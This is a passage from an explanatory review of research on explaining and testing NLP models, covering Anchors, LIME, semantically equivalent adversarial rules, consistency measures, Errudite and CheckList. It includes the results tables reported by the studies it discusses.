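Some of the anchors exposed odd behavior. A system for answering questions about pictures was asked what animal appeared in a photograph of a dog, and the anchor for its answer, "dog", was the word "What". It also answered "dog" to the randomly generated question "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" A high LIME weight on "What" would have suggested a problem, but the anchor also shows that the problem extends to other questions containing that word.

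The rules for a model predicting whether former prisoners would be rearrested were more troubling. One predicted rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior convictions whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. A rule for an income model predicted that someone who had never married and had no capital gains or losses would earn at most $50,000 a year.

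### Tests of whether users could predict the model

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the explanations with simulated users on three datasets, about income, rearrest and loans. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each dataset. A simulated user relied on the explanation of one prediction to predict the model's labels on the test set. A user given an anchor made a prediction only when the rule applied, while a "naive" user given a LIME explanation applied its weights to every example.

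Across the nine combinations, the anchor users' average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, while the naive LIME users' was between 65.7% and 81.0%. Two of the anchor results, both for rearrest, were slightly below 95%. The guarantee applies to perturbations, not test data, so these results don't contradict it.

The naive user is a weak baseline, since a sensible person wouldn't apply a local explanation everywhere. A second simulated LIME user made a prediction only when the surrogate's probability was high enough. The researchers used the test set itself to choose a cutoff for each model that would match the anchor user's precision. LIME then had higher coverage in five of the nine combinations, and anchors had higher coverage in the other four. Real users couldn't set the cutoff this way, and it varied from 67% to 91%. But the result suggests that LIME's weights contain an amount of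 information comparable to that in anchors, and that the difficulty is knowing when to rely on them.

A single anchor often covers very little. For the boosted trees on the rearrest data, an anchor covered 4.8% of the test set on average. Ten anchors chosen with a version of submodular pick together covered about 50%. The workshop paper reported higher coverage for two other models, with only two rules covering 65% of an income dataset and 81% of a hospital readmissions dataset.

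The human experiment involved 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and rearrest data, they looked at ten predictions without explanations and tried to predict the model's output on ten new examples. They repeated this after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. Each student used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. They also predicted a model's answers to questions about two pictures, before and after seeing an explanation. Students were to answer only if very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know".

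The table gives precision, the share of answers that were right. The number in brackets is perceived coverage, the share of examples that students chose to answer.

| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% (79.6%) | 83.1% (63.5%) | 61.5% (39.8%) | 68.4% (30.8%) |
| One from LIME | 68.3% (89.2%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 76.3% (54.2%) |
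| One anchor | 100.0% (43.1%) | 97.8% (24.6%) | 93.0% (31.9%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% (78.5%) | 72.9% (63.1%) | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4% (62.3%) | 95.8% (45.4%) | – | – |

Precision was much higher with anchors than with LIME in four of the six comparisons. The clearest example of LIME misleading people is the first picture, where students who saw a LIME explanation answered far more questions than before but got a smaller share of them right. Anchors were also quicker to use. After one explanation on the income data, students took 13.0 seconds per prediction with anchors and 28.5 with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

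The other two comparisons don't favor anchors. After one explanation on the rearrest data, precision was about the same, but students with LIME answered more than twice as many questions. After two explanations on the income data, LIME was slightly ahead on precision and well ahead on coverage. Multiplying precision by coverage suggests that students with LIME were right on about 71% of all the examples and those with anchors on about 54%, while both groups were wrong on 8%.

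Whether low coverage is a weakness depends on how harmful a mistake would be. "I don't know" is the correct response when the rule doesn't apply, and a person deciding whether to rely on a medical model may well accept fewer answers if they also make fewer errors. The 2018 paper emphasizes the gain in precision. In his dissertation, Ribeiro described the same data in a more balanced way, as a trade-off in which LIME generally had better coverage. He also wrote that LIME improved precision over no explanation everywhere except on the first picture, but in the rearrest data, precision was 83.1% with no explanation and 72.9% after two LIME explanations.

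These samples are small. If the students divided evenly, about 13 used each method on each dataset, and the 97.8% for one anchor on the rearrest data comes from about thirty answers. The researchers who ran the study had also invented both methods, so later independent tests matter a good deal.

### Long rules, conflicting rules and complex outputs

Anchors is least useful when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary, because almost any change to the input would reverse it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man with a predicted 57% chance of earning over $50,000. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country, so it hardly applies to anyone else and shows only that the prediction was close to the boundary. They write that a LIME explanation "may be preferred" in such cases.

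An anchor can also be empty. According to the documentation for Alibi, an open-source library that includes the method, this happens when perturbing the input almost never changes the label, which is common if nearly all the training examples belong to one class.

Two anchors that predict different labels may apply to the same new input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, because each rule is highly precise and submodular pick favors rules that don't overlap much. If it happens, they suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. However, *ReasonX* (2026), which compares Anchors with a method that takes its rules from a decision tree, reports that requiring more confidence made Anchors' rules longer and reduced their coverage. Anchors was also roughly ten to a hundred times slower, because it runs the model repeatedly for each explanation. *MAnchors* (2025)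 tries to speed this up by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

A rule also needs a definite output to predict. That is simple for a classifier with two labels but not for a translation system. For translation, the 2018 paper explains one property of the output at a time, such as whether the Portuguese sentence contains "esta", and leaves explaining an entire output to future work.

### What the 95% refers to

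Changing the perturbation distribution can change the anchor even if the model stays the same. In the invented review, each word was missing from half of the versions. If each word independently remained in 96% of them instead, "bad" would be present in 96% of the versions containing "not", so {not} would have a precision of 96% and would qualify as an anchor. The classifier would still label a version negative if it contained "not" without "bad", but the search would rarely sample one.

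Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested anchors much more strictly. They translated boosted-tree models into logical formulas and used a solver to look for any input that satisfied an anchor but got a different label. They found one for 80.5% of the anchors on the income data, 99.4% on the rearrest data and 3.0% on the loan data. In one example, an animal classifier labeled a pit viper a reptile, and the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". That anchor also fits a toad, which the model correctly labeled an amphibian.

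These figures don't show that Anchors breaks its guarantee. An anchor fails the test if it has a single exception, even a combination of features that no real person has, but the guarantee allows it to be wrong for 5% of perturbations. Ruling out every exception also requires longer rules. On the rearrest data, the solver needed 6.0 conditions on average, compared with 3.3 for anchors.

The criticism is fairer as a response to how the 2018 paper describes anchors. The paper says that once a rule holds, changes to the rest of the input "do not matter", and adds the word "almost" only later in the same passage. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes this description and argues that the rules often don't meet it. Anchors is unsuitable for a user who needs a rule without exceptions, perhaps for a safety case. Someone who wants to know what a model usually does with similar inputs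 needs a weaker guarantee, but still has to decide whether the perturbations resemble the inputs they care about.

### How Anchors behaves on text

In practice, text perturbations are often less realistic than those in the Anchors paper. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) found that the released Anchors code, by default, has a one-half chance of replacing each word outside the rule with the token "UNK". The code does not offer the Anchors paper's method of substituting similar words, although it can use BERT to fill the gaps. It also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage.

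Lopardo and colleagues then worked out mathematically which rules this procedure should select. They assumed that the search checks every rule and that the classifier uses TF-IDF, which represents text by counting each word and giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection.

One of their examples is a classifier that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor should be {very, good}, and it is when "very" appears up to four times. With four copies and only "good" held fixed, the chance that the perturbations remove every "very" is 1 in 16, so the precision of {good} is 93.75%, just under the threshold. With five copies, the chance falls to 1 in 32 and the precision rises to 96.9%. The anchor then becomes {good}, because it meets the threshold and is shorter, even though the classifier also requires "very".

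The results for linear classifiers are more reassuring. The theory predicts that Anchors selects the words that contribute most to the predicted label, after adjusting for how rare they are, and adds them in order until the precision is high enough. An anchor is then much like the top of a list of feature attributions. Lopardo and colleagues tested this on three sets of reviews by measuring the overlap between the anchors and the words their theory predicted, where 1 is a perfect match. The average overlap was between 0.59 and 0.82 for predictions with a probability below 0.75, but only between 0.32 and 0.69 across all positive predictions.

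The overlap is lower for confident predictions because many different short rules pass the threshold, and the released code in effect picks one at random. The same thing happened with simple neural networks. A user who sees one of these anchors could easily assume that its words are special, when a different run might have produced other words. Tabular data can have a similar problem. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, ran Anchors repeatedly on identical inputs from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and got an average of seven different rules for each input.

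## From explaining predictions to searching for failures, 2018–2019

LIME and Anchors explain why a model made a prediction that someone has already chosen to examine. If the prediction is correct, the explanation gives little warning that the model would get the same question wrong if it were reworded. One visual question-answering system correctly answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but answered "green" when the question used the British spelling "colour". To explain the first answer, LIME would delete words from the question and Anchors would replace some of them, but neither looks for rewordings that keep the meaning.

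Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, introduced a method for finding when a model goes wrong, rather than explaining why it gave a particular answer. Like Anchors, published the same year, the method treats the model as a black box.

### Paraphrases that change the answer

The method first looks for semantically equivalent adversaries (SEAs). A SEA is a paraphrase, $x'$, that means the same as the original input, $x$, but gets a different prediction:

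$$\mathrm{SEA}(x,x') = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\mathrm{SemEq}(x,x') \wedge f(x) \neq f(x')\bigr]$$

$\mathrm{SemEq}$ is 1 if the two sentences have the same meaning, and $\wedge$ means "and". Checking whether the prediction changed is easy, but it is difficult to produce paraphrases and judge whether they mean the same thing.

To produce them, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models to translate between English and two other languages, Portuguese and French. Translating a sentence into these languages and back gives many slightly different versions, each with a probability, $P(x'|x)$. A high probability suggests a natural sentence with the right meaning. But these probabilities aren't comparable between sentences. If a sentence has ten perfect paraphrases, they have to share the probability, so each looks worse than the only good paraphrase of some other sentence. The method therefore compares each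 paraphrase with the chance of getting the original sentence back:

$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

If the original comes back with probability 0.2 and a paraphrase with probability 0.05, the paraphrase scores 0.25. Crowd workers judged a set of paraphrases, and the researchers chose the cutoff that best separated those judged equivalent from the rest, 0.0008. A paraphrase could therefore pass even if it was 1,250 times less probable than the original. The search then tries paraphrases on the model until the prediction changes or the scores fall below the cutoff.

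### From one paraphrase to a general rule

Few developers would read hundreds of SEAs. The method therefore turns them into semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), which are search-and-replace rules that cause mistakes on many inputs.

If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" changes a prediction, the simplest rule is to replace "What" with "Which". The method also generates more specific rules that include the next word ("What color" becomes "Which color") and more general ones that use parts of speech ("What" plus any noun becomes "Which" plus that noun).

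Some of these rules produce nonsense. Replacing every "What" with "Which" turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", so a filter keeps only the rules that preserve meaning at least 90% of the time, according to the score $S$. From the remaining rules, the method chooses a set $R$ of at most $B$ to show a person:

$$\max_{|R| \le B}\ \sum_{x \in X}\ \max_{r \in R}\ S(x,r(x))\ \mathrm{SEA}(x,r(x))$$

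Here $r(x)$ is the input after applying rule $r$, and $X$ is a set of examples that the model gets right. Each example counts only once, through the best paraphrase that changes its prediction. As in LIME's submodular pick, a greedy algorithm builds the set of rules, favoring those that affect new examples. A person then reviews the chosen rules and rejects any that change the meaning.

The rule that replaces "What" with "Which" before a noun flipped 3.9% of the visual question-answering system's correct answers to wrong ones. Asked "What kind of floor is it?", the system answered "wood", but with "Which kind" it answered "marble". This happened because every question in its training data began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". The held-out questions came from the same source, so neither measuring accuracy on them nor explaining the system's answers to them would have tested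 a "Which" question. This rule and three others together flipped more than 10% of the correct answers.

Other models had similar problems. A sentiment classifier labeled "Excellent film" positive and "Excellent movie" negative. A system that answers questions about a paragraph gave the correct length of the Rhine, 1,230 km, but when the question ended with two question marks it answered "more than 1,050,000", the population of Cologne. Adding the second question mark made 3% of that system's correct answers wrong.

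### Experts against the search

Ribeiro and colleagues first compared the automatic search with crowd workers, using 100 picture questions and 100 review sentences that the models got right. For each example, three workers had ten attempts each to write a paraphrase that changed the prediction, and other workers judged whether it kept the original meaning. The workers succeeded on 34% of picture questions and 25% of reviews, almost the same as the search (36% and 26%). Success was highest, at 45% and 33%, when workers chose from the search's five highest-scoring candidates.

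People and the search often found different failures. People rewrote sentences more freely, for example changing "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?" The translation models tend to keep the structure of a sentence, so they rarely produce changes like that.

The second study involved 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. They wrote up to ten replacement rules for each task, trying to cause as many mistakes as possible without changing the meaning. They then reviewed 20 SEARs and kept at most ten. The table shows the share of correct predictions that each set of rules flipped.

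| Rules | Picture questions | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the experts | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| SEARs that the experts accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Both together | 15.7% | 12.5% |

Reviewing SEARs was also faster, taking 10.1 minutes on average for the picture questions, compared with 16.9 minutes for writing rules. Some gap was to be expected, because the experts had about a quarter of an hour to try out ideas by hand, while the search had already tried its rules on all the validation data. But the comparison is still useful, because a developer with limited time is in much the same position as these experts.

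The search still needed the experts. On average, they accepted only 8.7 of the 20 rules for picture questions, although all 20 had passed the 90% filter. One rejected rule produced "Where is the water bottles". They accepted far more of the rules for reviews, 17.3 of 20.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to repair the models. They altered the training data using the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted, and retrained the models on the original and altered examples together. On inputs altered by these rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews. Error on ordinary validation data hardly changed, moving from 44.4% to 45.7% for picture questions and from 22.1% to 21.3% for reviews. This shows that developers can fix a known fault with little effect on ordinary accuracy, but not that the models became less sensitive to rewording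 in general, because the same rules produced both the extra training data and the test.

### Answers that contradict each other

A model can also fail by giving answers that can't all be true. *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) describes a system that correctly answered "1" when asked "How many birds?" about a photograph. It then answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?" Held-out accuracy would count the first answer as correct but would not reveal the contradictions, because the test set would not include the other questions.

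Ribeiro's dissertation had proposed a measure for this, called implication consistency. It treats a dataset as a graph in which an arrow from $i$ to $j$ means that if $y_i$ is the right answer to question $x_i$, then $y_j$ must be the right answer to $x_j$. With $E$ as the set of arrows,

$$\mathrm{Consistency} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in E} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\ \mathbb{1}[f(x_j)=y_j]}{\sum_{(i,j) \in E} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

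The denominator counts the arrows that start from a correct answer, and the numerator counts those where the model also gets the implied answer right. The model got the original bird question right but all three implied answers wrong, so its three arrows add 3 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. If the model gets an original question wrong, that question's arrows don't count.

The arrows can also represent relationships other than logical ones. An arrow can link a sentence to its paraphrase to test robustness, as SEARs do, or link two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's race to test fairness.

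The dissertation describes its results as preliminary. It used hand-written rules to generate implied questions for two systems that answer questions about pictures, one of which had an extra module for counting. The systems' average consistency was 71.7% and 76.2% on the first version of VQA, a standard dataset, and 65.3% and 70.2% on the second.

For the 2019 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues built a new question generator around a parser, a program that identifies the subject and object of a sentence. They also added a third system that answers questions about pictures and four that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. To check the generated questions, they showed crowd workers an original question and its answer without the picture. The workers attempted 99% of the implied questions and got 97% of those right, but attempted only 13% of unrelated questions about the same pictures.

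The three picture systems averaged between 72.5% and 75.0% consistency, and the four paragraph systems between 70.9% and 72.9%. More accurate systems were not reliably more consistent. The worst results came from questions like "Are there 2 birds?" when the right count was one. The systems answered between 22.4% and 35.3% of these correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and the system with the counting module did worst. Numbers appeared in 12.3% of the original answers but in only 0.3% of the questions, so the systems had probably learned to produce numbers as answers but not how to handle them in questions.

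Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the systems lack real comprehension of many answers they get right. However, a bias toward answering "yes" could explain part of the pattern. The systems did well on implied questions whose right answer is "yes", such as "Are there any birds?", and badly on those whose right answer is "no". The paper notes that "yes" is the right answer to 87% of the questions in the original dataset that start with "Do you see a". The systems contradicted themselves whatever the cause, but a bias toward "yes" is a more specific fault than a lack of comprehension, and probably easier to fix.

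Ribeiro and colleagues also retrained the systems with implied questions added to the training data. They tested the retrained systems on new questions from their generator and on implications written by crowd workers. The table shows the results for the picture systems before and after retraining.

| Picture system | Accuracy | Consistency, generated questions | Consistency, questions written by people |
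|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.5% → 60.8% | 72.7% → 94.4% | 73.0% → 75.6% |
| With counting module | 65.2% → 64.8% | 75.0% → 94.1% | 73.8% → 77.3% |
| Bilinear attention network | 64.5% → 64.6% | 72.4% → 95.0% | 72.3% → 77.9% |

Consistency rose by about 20 points on questions from the generator but by only 3 to 6 points on questions written by people. These included negation, numbers written as words, and common sense, such as whether a double-decker bus has two levels. One of the paragraph systems became no more consistent on them. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the generator's patterns, and the repairs with SEARs might also have looked much weaker on rewordings written by people. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that adding data can't cover every implication and may introduce new biases.

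Ray, Sikka and colleagues had much the same idea. In *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, they built a dataset for measuring consistency in systems that answer questions about images, and their example was a red balloon instead of a red rose.

### Errudite: testing guesses about errors

Both projects generate new inputs. Developers also learn about models by reading their mistakes on existing data. In 2019, a year before CheckList, Tongshuang Wu led work with Ribeiro and other colleagues to make this more rigorous, published as *Errudite*. In ten papers they surveyed, researchers had labeled the likely causes of only 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. The labels were also vague. When people in the Errudite study tried to reproduce one published error category from its description, the groups they selected ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

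Errudite is an interactive tool in which the user writes a precise query, applies it to the whole dataset, including the model's correct answers, and then changes the inputs to test the suspected cause of an error. In the main example, a system was asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who* and answered John Debney, who arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten experts in the study suspected that the system often confused the right answer with other names or numbers of the same type.

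A query found 192 errors that fit this description. But the system was 79% accurate on all questions whose paragraphs contained a possible distractor, compared with 68% overall, so distractors were not a general weakness. Wu and colleagues replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 paragraphs with a meaningless symbol. The system switched to the right answer in 48% of cases, switched to a different wrong answer in 29%, and kept choosing the same place in the text in 23%. The distractor was therefore clearly responsible for about half of these errors, which reading them could not have shown.

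When a user edits one example, Errudite suggests general rewrite rules, using a technique that Wu and colleagues credit to the SEARs paper. Its main limitation is that users must guess the possible causes of errors in advance. *iSEA* (2022) makes this criticism and describes a tool that automatically finds groups of inputs with many errors.

### Why the authors moved

In the Anchors study, LIME explanations sometimes made students more willing to answer without making them more accurate. When Ribeiro and his colleagues turned from explaining predictions to looking for failures directly, they gave other reasons for the change.

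Ribeiro's dissertation describes three separate problems. People can't read complex models, models may react to trivial changes in wording, and standard evaluation ignores how a model's answers relate to each other. LIME and Anchors address the first, SEARs the second and implication consistency the third. The dissertation calls SEARs complementary to LIME and Anchors.

Ribeiro makes the clearest argument in its concluding "lessons learned", where he applies his point about different information needs to the search for bugs. He imagines a lending model that is more likely to approve an applicant who writes "Director of Marketing" than one who writes "Marketing Director". He says SEAs and SEARs could expose a bug like this when LIME and Anchors would not, even if the model were a transparent linear one. Someone could read all its weights but would still have to think of comparing those two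 job titles. By this argument, models would need tests even if their explanations were perfectly faithful.

Explanations also led Ribeiro to study consistency. In his chapter on the subject, he recalls that anchors had shown some models to be too stable, giving the same answer even when the question's meaning changed, while SEARs had shown others to be too sensitive. Both faults concern how predictions relate to each other, which accuracy doesn't measure. Another lesson is that people who rely on a single aggregate score can start to confuse it with the real goal, and that trying to understand a model makes them think about the goal again.

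Ribeiro gave a similar account in the abstract of a Stanford talk, which took place between the Errudite and CheckList papers. He presented Errudite together with "ongoing work" that borrowed ideas from software engineering, such as unit tests, which are small checks of single parts of a program. He wrote that both were about evaluating language models beyond their accuracy.

Practical advantages may also have mattered, though this is an inference. A developer can count the mistakes a rule causes, add examples to the training data and count again. Developers have no equally simple way to act on most explanations, and the dissertation lists making better use of people's feedback as an unsolved problem.

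### Was it a turn?

The emphasis shifted from explaining predictions to finding and understanding errors. This was the main aim of SEARs, the consistency paper and Errudite, none of which proposed a new way to explain a single correct prediction. Explanation was still part of the work, and the dissertation's conclusion describes SEAs and SEARs as "different kinds of explanations" meant to uncover bugs.

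They also kept promoting the older methods. After joining Microsoft, Ribeiro presented LIME in the company's *The Science Behind InterpretML*. He also discussed Anchors and the consistency paper in *Anchors as Explanations*, a February 2020 episode of the Data Skeptic podcast. Guestrin (2022) still taught both methods in his machine-learning lectures at Stanford.

Research on explanation also continued. Ribeiro's publication list at the University of Washington includes a 2021 study of whether explanations help teams of people and AI systems, and two papers from 2022, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* and *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to write realistic variations of a sentence, with control over the kind of change. They used the variations to improve explanations,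 analyze errors and provide training data.

In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) returned to the problem that had motivated Anchors: how far a person can generalize from an explanation of one prediction. They argued that people often form an informal picture of a model from a few such explanations, and proposed a mathematical framework for measuring how good that picture is.

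## Behavioral testing: how CheckList works and what it found

SEARs could find models whose predictions change when the input is reworded, and implied questions could find models that contradict themselves, but neither would show whether a model understands "before" and "after". Each new kind of failure seemed to need its own method. In their ACL talk, Ribeiro and colleagues joked that checking a model meant writing paper after paper. This was a lot of work, and the insights from one model didn't carry over to the next. With CheckList, they tried to create a more general method that any developer could use on any language task.

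### Testing a model the way programmers test software

Programmers usually check a program with many small tests rather than by measuring its average performance on a random sample of inputs. Each test runs one part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test might give a sorting function 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. In behavioral testing, programmers choose the inputs based on what the program should do, without looking at how it works. The tests therefore stay valid if someone rewrites the program, and a customer who has never seen the code can write them.

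Developers don't build a neural network with one module for negation and another for names, so it has no obvious parts to test separately. Ribeiro and colleagues instead divide the tests by capability, a general language skill that most tasks need, and suggest starting with ten capabilities.

| Capability | Example of correct behavior |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | "This was a good flight" is positive |
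| Taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms, categories) | "More optimistic" means the same as "less pessimistic" |
| Robustness | A typo in "thanks" doesn't change a tweet's sentiment |
| Named entities | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" doesn't change it either |
| Fairness | "I am a black woman" is neutral |
| Temporal order | Eating before 10pm is different from eating after 10pm |
| Negation | "The food is not poor" is not a complaint |
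| Coreference | "He" and "she" refer to different people |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" |
| Logic | If question A duplicates question B, then B duplicates A |

The list isn't exhaustive, and users should add capabilities that matter for their own task. In the talk, Ribeiro and colleagues explained that the same capabilities apply to very different tasks, and only the correct behavior changes. For example, replacing one person's name with another shouldn't change a tweet's sentiment, but if two questions match, replacing the name in only one of them should mean they no longer do.

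### Three types of test

A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple examples with known labels, such as "I didn't love the food", which is labeled negative. It is the closest equivalent to a unit test in software. MFTs are good at exposing shortcuts because sentences this short contain no other evidence that a model could use to guess the right answer.

An invariance test (INV) changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same. For example, one tweet thanks American Airlines for putting the writer on a different flight to Chicago, and the test replaces "Chicago" with "Dallas". For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so a tiny shift from one label to another didn't count.

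A directional expectation test (DIR) changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction or to a known label. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. This test is lenient, since a model that ignored the added sentence would pass. In duplicate question detection, changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of two duplicate questions about England's population should change the prediction to "not duplicate".

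Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, put all three types into one formula. Each test case is a pair $(X, b)$, where $X$ is a list of inputs and $b$ is a function that looks at the model's predictions for them, $\hat{Y}$, and returns 1 if they are as expected and 0 if not. The pass rate for a set of test cases, $\mathcal{F}$, is

$$s_{\mathcal{F}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{(X,b)\in\mathcal{F}} b(\hat{Y})$$

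CheckList reports the failure rate, $1 - s_{\mathcal{F}}$. In an MFT, $X$ contains one input and $b$ checks its label. In an INV, $X$ contains the original and one or more changed copies, and $b$ returns 1 only if every copy gets the same label as the original. The failure rate of an INV therefore depends on how many copies the tester makes. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, the failure rate for the same model would be 5% with one copy per tweet and about 40% with ten.

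CheckList organizes tests in a matrix with capabilities as rows and test types as columns. The user thinks of one or more tests for each cell and leaves it empty if no test makes sense there. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the matrix with failure rates for Google's sentiment service.

| Capability | MFT | INV | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
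| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

The named-entities row shows why it helps to use more than one type of test. The service made no mistakes on the simple labeled sentences, but it changed its answer for about a fifth of real tweets when the location named in them was changed.

### Metamorphic testing, or how to test without labels

Minimum functionality tests need labels, but invariance tests and directional expectation tests don't, because they compare the model's outputs with each other instead of with a known answer. Developers can therefore run them on unlabeled text, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with tweets about airlines.

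They credit this idea to metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, confirming that a route is the shortest means solving the whole problem again. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$. A program that returns different distances for the two directions must be wrong, even if nobody knows the true distance. If the route passes through a point $v$, the distances from $x$ to $v$ and from $v$ to $y$ must also add up to the total. Chen and colleagues chose the name because the new tests evolve from old ones. They particularly wanted to use tests that a program had passed,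 which programmers tended not to investigate further.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general definition. A metamorphic relation says that if some relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds between the inputs, another relation $\mathcal{R}_o$ must hold between the outputs of the program $f$:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\ldots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_n))$$

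In the Chicago example, $\mathcal{R}_i$ is "$x_2$ is the same tweet as $x_1$ with a different city" and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is "the labels are equal". Cho and colleagues searched for papers that had applied such relations to language and found 44, none from before 2018. They collected 191 different relations from these papers, and most of these relations require the output to stay the same.

When tests don't use labels, a model can pass by being consistently wrong. A classifier that labeled every tweet positive, for example, would pass every invariance test. The relations are also less certain for language than for road networks. The distance between two points is the same in both directions by definition, but a paraphrase or synonym may change the meaning slightly, in which case a different answer isn't a mistake. When Cho and colleagues ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4 and two other language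 models, an average of 18% of the tests failed. They checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. CheckList's share of false alarms is probably lower because its changes are mostly simpler, such as replacing a name or swapping two neighboring letters, but Ribeiro and colleagues don't report a figure.

### From one sentence to hundreds

Writing test sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList lets users write a template and lists of words to fill its gaps. To test negation, a user might turn "I didn't love the food" into "I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}." Suppose the user supplies three negations ("didn't", "can't say I" and "wouldn't say I"), four verbs ("love", "like", "enjoy" and "admire") and five nouns ("food", "flight", "service", "seat" and "crew"). CheckList combines them in every possible way to produce 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences, all of which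 should be negative.

If a model gets 46 of these 60 sentences wrong, its failure rate is 76.7%. The sentences aren't independent observations, because they use only three forms of negation. The model might have failed on all 20 sentences with "can't say I", all 20 with "wouldn't say I" and only six of those with "didn't". If the sentences were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 66% to 87%. But adding 20 sentences with a fourth negation that the model always handles correctly would lower the failure rate to 57.5%, well outside that interval, and adding 20 with one that it never handles correctly would raise the rate to 82.5%. Adding a hundred more nouns would show almost nothing new about how the model handles negation.

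In their talk, Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that the failure rate depends on the chosen test cases. They said its exact value matters less than whether it is high enough to worry about. Even that can be a matter of judgment, since a developer might reasonably count a test as passed if all the failures involve rare words.

Templates still depend on the user thinking of good words, so CheckList also gets suggestions from RoBERTa, a masked language model trained to predict words hidden in ordinary text. If the user types "I really {mask} the flight", RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The user then sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists and can reuse them in other tests.

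This sorting is often essential. In the public code repository for *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), RoBERTa's suggested replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie" are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". All of them fit the gap, but not all keep the sentence positive. Users can skip the sorting for a template like "This is a good {mask}", which stays positive whether the missing word is "idea" or "sign". They can also restrict the suggestions to synonyms or antonyms from WordNet, a database of relationships between words.

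The tool also includes lists of names, cities, nationalities and religions, and ready-made changes such as typos and contractions. The lists come partly from Wikidata, so they favor names that appear on Wikipedia. Ribeiro and colleagues published their own tests along with each tested model's predictions, so that developers could run a new model on the same sentences and compare the results. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) count about 177,000 of these test cases for sentiment, 205,000 for duplicate questions and 69,000 for reading comprehension.

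### What the sentiment tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the three commercial sentiment services in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on the movie reviews in SST-2. In the talk, they said each sentiment test had 500 cases. The table shows the percentage of cases each system failed.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
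|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative words | MFT | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Plainly neutral sentences | MFT | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Change the location | INV | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a random link or username | INV | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | DIR | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | MFT | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
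| Negation at the end of the sentence | MFT | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
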